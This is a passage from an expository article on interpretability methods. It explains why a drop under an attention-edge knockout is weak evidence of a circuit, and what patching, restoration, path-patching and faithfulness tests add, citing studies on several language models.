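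Salazar and colleagues also measured probabilities, which would detect a weaker influence but might still miss this one. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "square" would rise only from 0.00005 to 0.018, whereas the change would be clear in the logit difference. The 0 per cent for synthetic recognition therefore shows that the image tokens dominate, but the text may still contribute.

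A model whose image tokens represent a circle and whose question tokens represent a square is also in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. It may handle this conflict differently from two sources that agree. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs that the model answered correctly, so their results provide little evidence about the route it uses when it answers incorrectly.

The tasks also require only short answers. The main routes stayed the same when Salazar and colleagues started the reply with several words, such as "The star is located at the", but the model still only had to produce the word that decides the answer. In a longer reply, it can write down information from its input and use that text later.

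Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the image caused no observed loss in accuracy, as long as the question's tokens could still attend to it. When the model reasoned step by step, the same block lowered accuracy. Starting the block after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of that loss, while starting it after 64 caused only a small loss.

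Replacing the image's keys and values with those from another scene confirmed this. The replacement shifted the model's answers towards the count in the other scene, but the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed. So the model may depend on the image at the start of a reply and on its own words by the end, and a result for one-word answers does not apply to the whole reply.

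The localisation results also show that the route found can depend on the data. If Salazar and colleagues had used only synthetic pictures, they would have found no sign of the text route in Qwen, although it determines about 90 per cent of the answers on natural images. The other 10 per cent followed the image. The natural pairs tested only left and right, and questions about top and bottom, or photographs with fewer objects, could give a different split.

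## Which further tests turn a drop into evidence about a circuit?

A knockout tests whether an edge is necessary, meaning that the answer gets worse when only that edge is removed. Showing that the edge is sufficient requires a separate test of whether its content can produce the answer when nothing else in the model supplies it.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the last position needs information about both the company, Beats Music, and the relation, ownership. If one edge carries the company and another carries the relation, blocking either ruins the answer, so both are necessary. Neither is sufficient, because the company alone could just as well lead to its founder or its headquarters. If two edges each carry the answer, "Apple", either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

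### Patching and removal measure different quantities

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, makes this difference exact for a simplified model. Several carriers, such as attention heads, each add something to the residual stream. The model then chooses between two outcomes by the sign of a score:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

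Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly carrier $i$ writes on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is how far one unit of it moves the score, and $s_0(x)$ is everything else. Take a prompt $x_A$ with a positive score and a prompt $x_B$ with a negative one. Patching carrier $i$ from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$$

while removing the carrier from that run changes it by

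$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching depends on how much the carrier differs between the two prompts, and the effect of removal depends only on its level on $x_B$. Khemais proves that neither quantity sets a limit on the other. The proof includes a construction that, with two carriers, $\beta_i = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, gives these numbers:

| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
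| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Prompt B with carrier 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B without carrier 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either carrier alone changes the outcome, but removing either one alone does not, so each would seem decisive in a patching study and unnecessary in a removal study. Self-repair doesn't explain this difference, because the carriers in this model don't react to each other.

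Removing a carrier can also change the outcome when patching it does not. Suppose carrier 1 is −3 on both prompts, while carrier 2 is 6 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B, so the scores are 3 and −1. Patching carrier 1 changes nothing, but removing it from prompt B raises the score to 2 and changes the outcome. Carrier 1 is an enabling condition, which the model needs even though it is the same on both prompts.

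The theorem covers removal without a replacement, which is closest to value zeroing. A knockout instead moves the head's output towards the average over the remaining keys. This shift also differs from the one patching causes, so knockout and patching can likewise disagree about an edge.

Khemais found a milder mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values for questions in two formats. Patching the output of the first layer's feed-forward network alone switched the model's top answer in 85 per cent of cases. After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the model still answered 57 per cent of the questions in the affected format correctly. Nearly all its errors were the ones a model would make if it ignored the format. The removal therefore damaged the right function, but much less than the patching result suggests.

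Removing a head's output and restoring it can also have their largest effects in different layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that fills in a column of a table after reading other rows. In one task, the missing value was $a \cdot b + c$, for three numbers in the same row. They removed one head at a time from normal runs, and separately restored one head's normal output in runs with corrupted numbers. For one of the three heads in each layer, removal did the most harm in layer 0, about five times as much as removing either of the other two heads at their peaks, but restoration helped most in layer 6.

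For the other two heads, the effects in both tests peaked in layers 12 and 13. In a second task, the square of a sum of 50 numbers, removing the first head had the largest effect in layer 16 (0.074 standard deviations) and nearly as large an effect in layer 0 (0.066). Restoring some heads in late layers made the prediction worse. These results come from two artificial datasets and concern whole heads, but they show that the layer where removing a component does the most damage may not be the layer where restoring it helps most.

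### Restoring what the block removed

A restoration test puts one edge's contribution back into a failed run, similar to how causal tracing restores internal vectors. The researcher saves what the edge contributes at the query position in a normal run, restores only that contribution in a run that fails because of a corrupted prompt or a group of blocked edges, and measures how much performance recovers.

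*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* expresses the result as a share of the loss, which makes models with different losses comparable:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If the damage lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the restoration raises it to 0.5, the recovery is 50 per cent.

Restoring the content of one blocked edge tests premise 2 of the inference, that the block changed nothing else that matters. If the answer comes back while the other damage remains, the loss of that content explains the drop better than general damage does. But if only one edge was blocked, restoring the head's original output also undoes the renormalisation of its attention weights. The answer must then come back regardless of what caused the drop, so the test can't identify the cause.

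Restoring too much is equally uninformative. When Gupta, Kumar and colleagues restored everything in a layer of TabPFN, they recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction at every depth, which was bound to happen because the later layers receive no other input.

The layer that restoration identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. Three prompts are too few to show how common this is, but a claim about a single layer needs to be tested on several phrasings of the same fact.

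### Patching one path from a counterfactual prompt

Path patching replaces information along a chosen route and leaves the same information intact everywhere else. Wang and colleagues introduced it for pairs of heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes.

1. The researcher chooses a reference prompt and a counterfactual prompt, such as "Beats Music is owned by" and "YouTube is owned by".
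2. The researcher writes the model as a set of paths from input to output. Wherever several later components read the same output, each gets its own copy.
3. The chosen paths receive the counterfactual prompt and all other paths receive the reference prompt.
4. The researcher compares the output with that of the normal run.

Path patching separates a layer's direct contribution to the output from its contribution through later layers. Suppose the first layer of a tiny model adds twice its input to the residual stream and the second adds three times its input. An input of 1 becomes 3 after the first layer and 12 after the second. If path patching feeds 0 into only the path that runs through both layers, the second layer receives 1 instead of 3, so it adds 3 instead of 9, and the output is 6. Removing the first layer entirely would give 4, because that would also delete the 2 it contributes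 directly to the output.

This is a better check of premise 2 than restoration, because no attention weight disappears and the new content comes from an ordinary prompt. It also makes step 4 more precise, because a change in the output shows that the output depends on something on that path that differs between the two prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that the effect of an intervention can depend on what replaces the original input. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. When they added noise to the number and let only one head read the noisy version, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1 per cent to 82.5 for one head and 83.9 for another. When they used a different number instead of noise, the probabilities were 88.0 and 88.3 per cent. These heads may carry the information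 that the token is a number, but not which number it is.

The same method can test a whole explanation. The researcher patches every path the explanation treats as unimportant and checks that the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction, the ability to continue "A B … A" with "B", in a two-layer model. They compared the resulting change in loss on each token with the change from patching every path through the heads responsible for induction.

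An account of a mechanism can name paths that matter and still miss most of the behaviour. The simplest published account of this one explained 28.2 per cent of the effect. Adding paths on which first-layer heads read the current token raised this to 48.6 per cent, and letting the model match several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. The remaining errors showed that one head also favours any word that has already appeared, and adding the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5 per cent.

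### Running the proposed circuit alone

If a set of edges is the circuit, the model should still produce the behaviour when everything else is replaced with its average value. Checking this tests step 5, the claim that the edge belongs to a circuit that produces the behaviour. It also tests premise 1, because information can no longer pass through the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues did this for their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. They measured performance, $F$, as the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. They set three standards. In the table, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, $K$ is a set of components within the circuit, $v$ is one component, and $\setminus$ means "without".

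| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small | 0.46, against $F(M) = 3.56$, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K$ | Small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| Minimality | For each $v$, some $K$ exists for which removing $v$ from $C \setminus K$ changes $F$ a lot | At least 1% of $F(M)$ for every head |

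Completeness is the hardest of the three criteria to meet. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. An explanation that includes just one circuit is faithful but incomplete, because removing that circuit leaves nothing of the explanation, while the full model can still do the task with the other circuit. A simpler version of Wang and colleagues' circuit, without backup heads, matched the full model's performance even more closely than the 26-head version, with a gap of only 0.1. But removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler version was incomplete.

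A circuit made only of edges with large drops may fail the standards of faithfulness, completeness and minimality for different reasons. It may be unfaithful because it leaves out edges that the model uses but can replace. It may be faithful but incomplete because blocking a second route caused no drop while the first was open. It may also fail minimality because it includes an edge to an attention sink. Blocking that edge causes a drop because the remaining attention weights are renormalised, but replacing its value with an average changes almost nothing, whatever else the researcher removes.

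### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A circuit should also predict what happens on inputs that were not used to find it. This is another test of step 5, and it guards against explanations that fit only the original prompts.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small avoids the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice. Mentioning the right name twice should therefore cause errors. In one of their prompts, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions Mary again, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives milk to, so the right name is Mary. On such prompts, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the errors.

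This supports the claim that duplicate detection matters, but it is weak evidence about any particular edge, since many circuits could detect duplicates. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. To test an edge, a prediction has to involve that edge, for instance by stating how the answer will change when both the information it carries and the rest of the prompt change.

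### One edge in layer 22

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Darve, combines several of these tests on a single edge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state that changes with every move in a sequence. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves, while the rest can be worked out from the moves in any order. The model outputs both parts after every move.

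1. The researchers changed the vector at the current bit's token in layer 12 so that it represented the opposite bit. The written token stayed the same.
2. They looked at cases where the edited bit and the written bit lead to different next bits. The share of answers that followed the edited bit, minus the share that followed the written one, was 0.595. In other words, about 80 per cent followed the edit.
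3. They blocked 38 candidates one at a time, including attention edges and groups of fine-tuned weights. Blocking one edge in layer 22, from the current bit's token to the position that predicts the next bit, lowered this selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035, a loss of 94 per cent. No other candidate removed more than 15 per cent.
4. As a matched control, they blocked the edge to the same position from the token for the other part of the state. Selectivity stayed at about 0.59.
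5. They put the layer 22 edge's contribution back, and selectivity returned to 0.595.
6. They repeated the test on new data. Selectivity fell from 0.525 to −0.050, stayed at 0.53 under the control block, and returned to 0.525 after restoration.

The thresholds were set in advance: a loss of at least 80 per cent from the block, a loss of at most 20 per cent from the control, and recovery of at least 70 per cent of the loss from the block.

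The control makes it unlikely that the drop came from general damage at the predicting position, unless the two edges carry very different amounts of attention. The restoration adds less evidence. Selectivity returned exactly to its starting value, as expected when the only thing removed is put back, so this result mainly confirms that the code blocked the intended edge.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the edited bit the same and changed the next move. The model's answer changed as the rules of the task require, with the correct new answer ahead of the alternative by 57 percentage points. The edited vector therefore holds a bit that the model updates, not a finished answer. Together with the blocking result, this is good evidence that the edited bit reaches the prediction through the layer 22 edge.

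It is less clear whether the model relies on this edge in an ordinary run. With the edge blocked and no edit, the model still predicted the next bit correctly in 82 per cent of cases on the first dataset and 79 per cent on the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is further evidence against general damage, but it also means that the model can usually get the bit another way, perhaps from the written token through edges in earlier layers. The researchers also didn't change the content of the layer 22 edge alone while every other route carried the original bit, which would have tested whether the edge is sufficient.

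The result doesn't carry over to a very similar task either. When the researchers trained the model on a different rule for updating the hidden bit, blocking the same edge removed only 24 per cent of the selectivity. Blocking the four edges that they also compared with random sets removed about two thirds. Blocking just one of the four, in layer 23, lowered selectivity by only 0.069, but leaving it out of the four-edge block reduced that block's effect by 0.258, so its apparent importance depends on which other edges are blocked. The researchers looked for these edges only in the Qwen model, although the edit also worked in Mistral 7B.

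### What patching one site at a time can miss

Patching also leaves some cases untested, even when the patched content comes from an ordinary prompt. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers two components, A and B, where B reads from A. Patching A lets B respond, and patching B leaves A normal, so these experiments do not test what happens when A changes and B does not respond as usual.

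Patching one component at a time can't tell some mechanisms apart. Suppose B copies A, so that their outputs $a$ and $b$ are equal, and both are normally 0. The model's score could be $b$ or $b + a(b - a)$. If we patch A to 1, B also becomes 1 and both formulas give 1. If we patch B to 1, A stays at 0 and both again give 1. But if we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives −1.

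Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches leave undetermined. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients. When the connection between the components is linear, single patches fix seven combinations of these coefficients, which leaves 30 per cent of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, the figure is 71.4 per cent. Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 runs on three language models, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when both components were patched together.

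Their remedy is to run the missing combinations. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the score when A is set to $u$ and B to $v$, with 0 standing for a component's normal output. Then

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the two mechanisms above, with $u = v = 1$, $T$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

They measured $T$ in GPT-2 small for the name movers and the earlier heads that direct them away from the repeated name. In the median run, $T$ was typically 2.6 per cent of a name mover's usual effect, but the largest value in a run was typically 17 per cent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met the size limits in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of the values for those heads were too close to numerical noise.

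So a name mover's separately measured effect predicts well what its output does after those earlier heads change. But the experiment fixed the name mover's output, and the earlier heads matter in the circuit mainly because they change where the name mover attends. The experiment therefore doesn't show that researchers can sum the effects of ordinary patches to these heads. The same caution applies to a circuit diagram that combines separately measured drops from single edges.

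### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

One might try to confirm that a layer stores a fact by checking whether editing that layer is the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tried this with 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer's feed-forward network contributed to recalling a fact, and then edited the weights of single layers to replace the fact with a false one.

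The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). Edits worked well in nearly every layer tested.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model collects in others. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. That seems right, and it applies to knockouts too. A drop is evidence about the information an edge carries during a run, but it doesn't necessarily show where changing the weights would work best.

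Later work has mostly widened this gap. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour resides where the edit was made. The steering experiments by Shih and colleagues also support this conclusion. In Qwen, adding a vector 77 times as long as the natural difference between two prompts at one layer produced 54 per cent of the reference effect on the answer, while patching in the natural vector at that layer produced 1.4 per cent.

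However, finer localisation may help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gives better edits than choosing layers by causal tracing. But given Wang and Veitch's result, better edits don't by themselves show that those neurons store the fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the researchers chose layers by trying edits, and the best layers overlapped with those that causal tracing found but did not match them exactly. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of correcting AI agents' errors, found no easy measurement that could predict before training whether a localised edit would work better than imitating the corrections.

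These studies edited weights or added vectors, whereas path patching replaces what one edge carries during a run. They show that producing the desired answer by changing a component is not enough to show what the component normally does, but they don't undermine path patching.

### Which claim needs which evidence

The table orders claims about an edge from the most modest to the most ambitious.

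| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| This block hurts this measure on these prompts. | Runs with and without the block, and a check that the code blocks the intended edge |
| The harm is specific to this edge. | Matched controls in the same layers, new prompts, and little damage to unrelated tasks |
| The harm comes from losing what the edge carries. | A similar drop when the value changes but the attention weights do not, and when any attention sink stays readable |
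| The edge carries content that depends on the prompt. | Replacing its value with one from a matched prompt moves the answer towards that prompt's answer |
| The edge belongs to a circuit that can do the task. | The circuit works alone, the edge matters within it, and the circuit and the full model respond alike when parts are removed |
| The edge carries this variable in the normal run. | Prompts that differ only in the variable, a replacement on this edge alone with all other routes open, and correct predictions of how the answer changes when the rest of the prompt changes |

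The patching results of Salazar and colleagues show that an edge can carry the variable even when blocking that edge does not cause a large drop. A researcher who applies the more demanding tests only to edges with large drops will therefore miss some edges that carry the variable.
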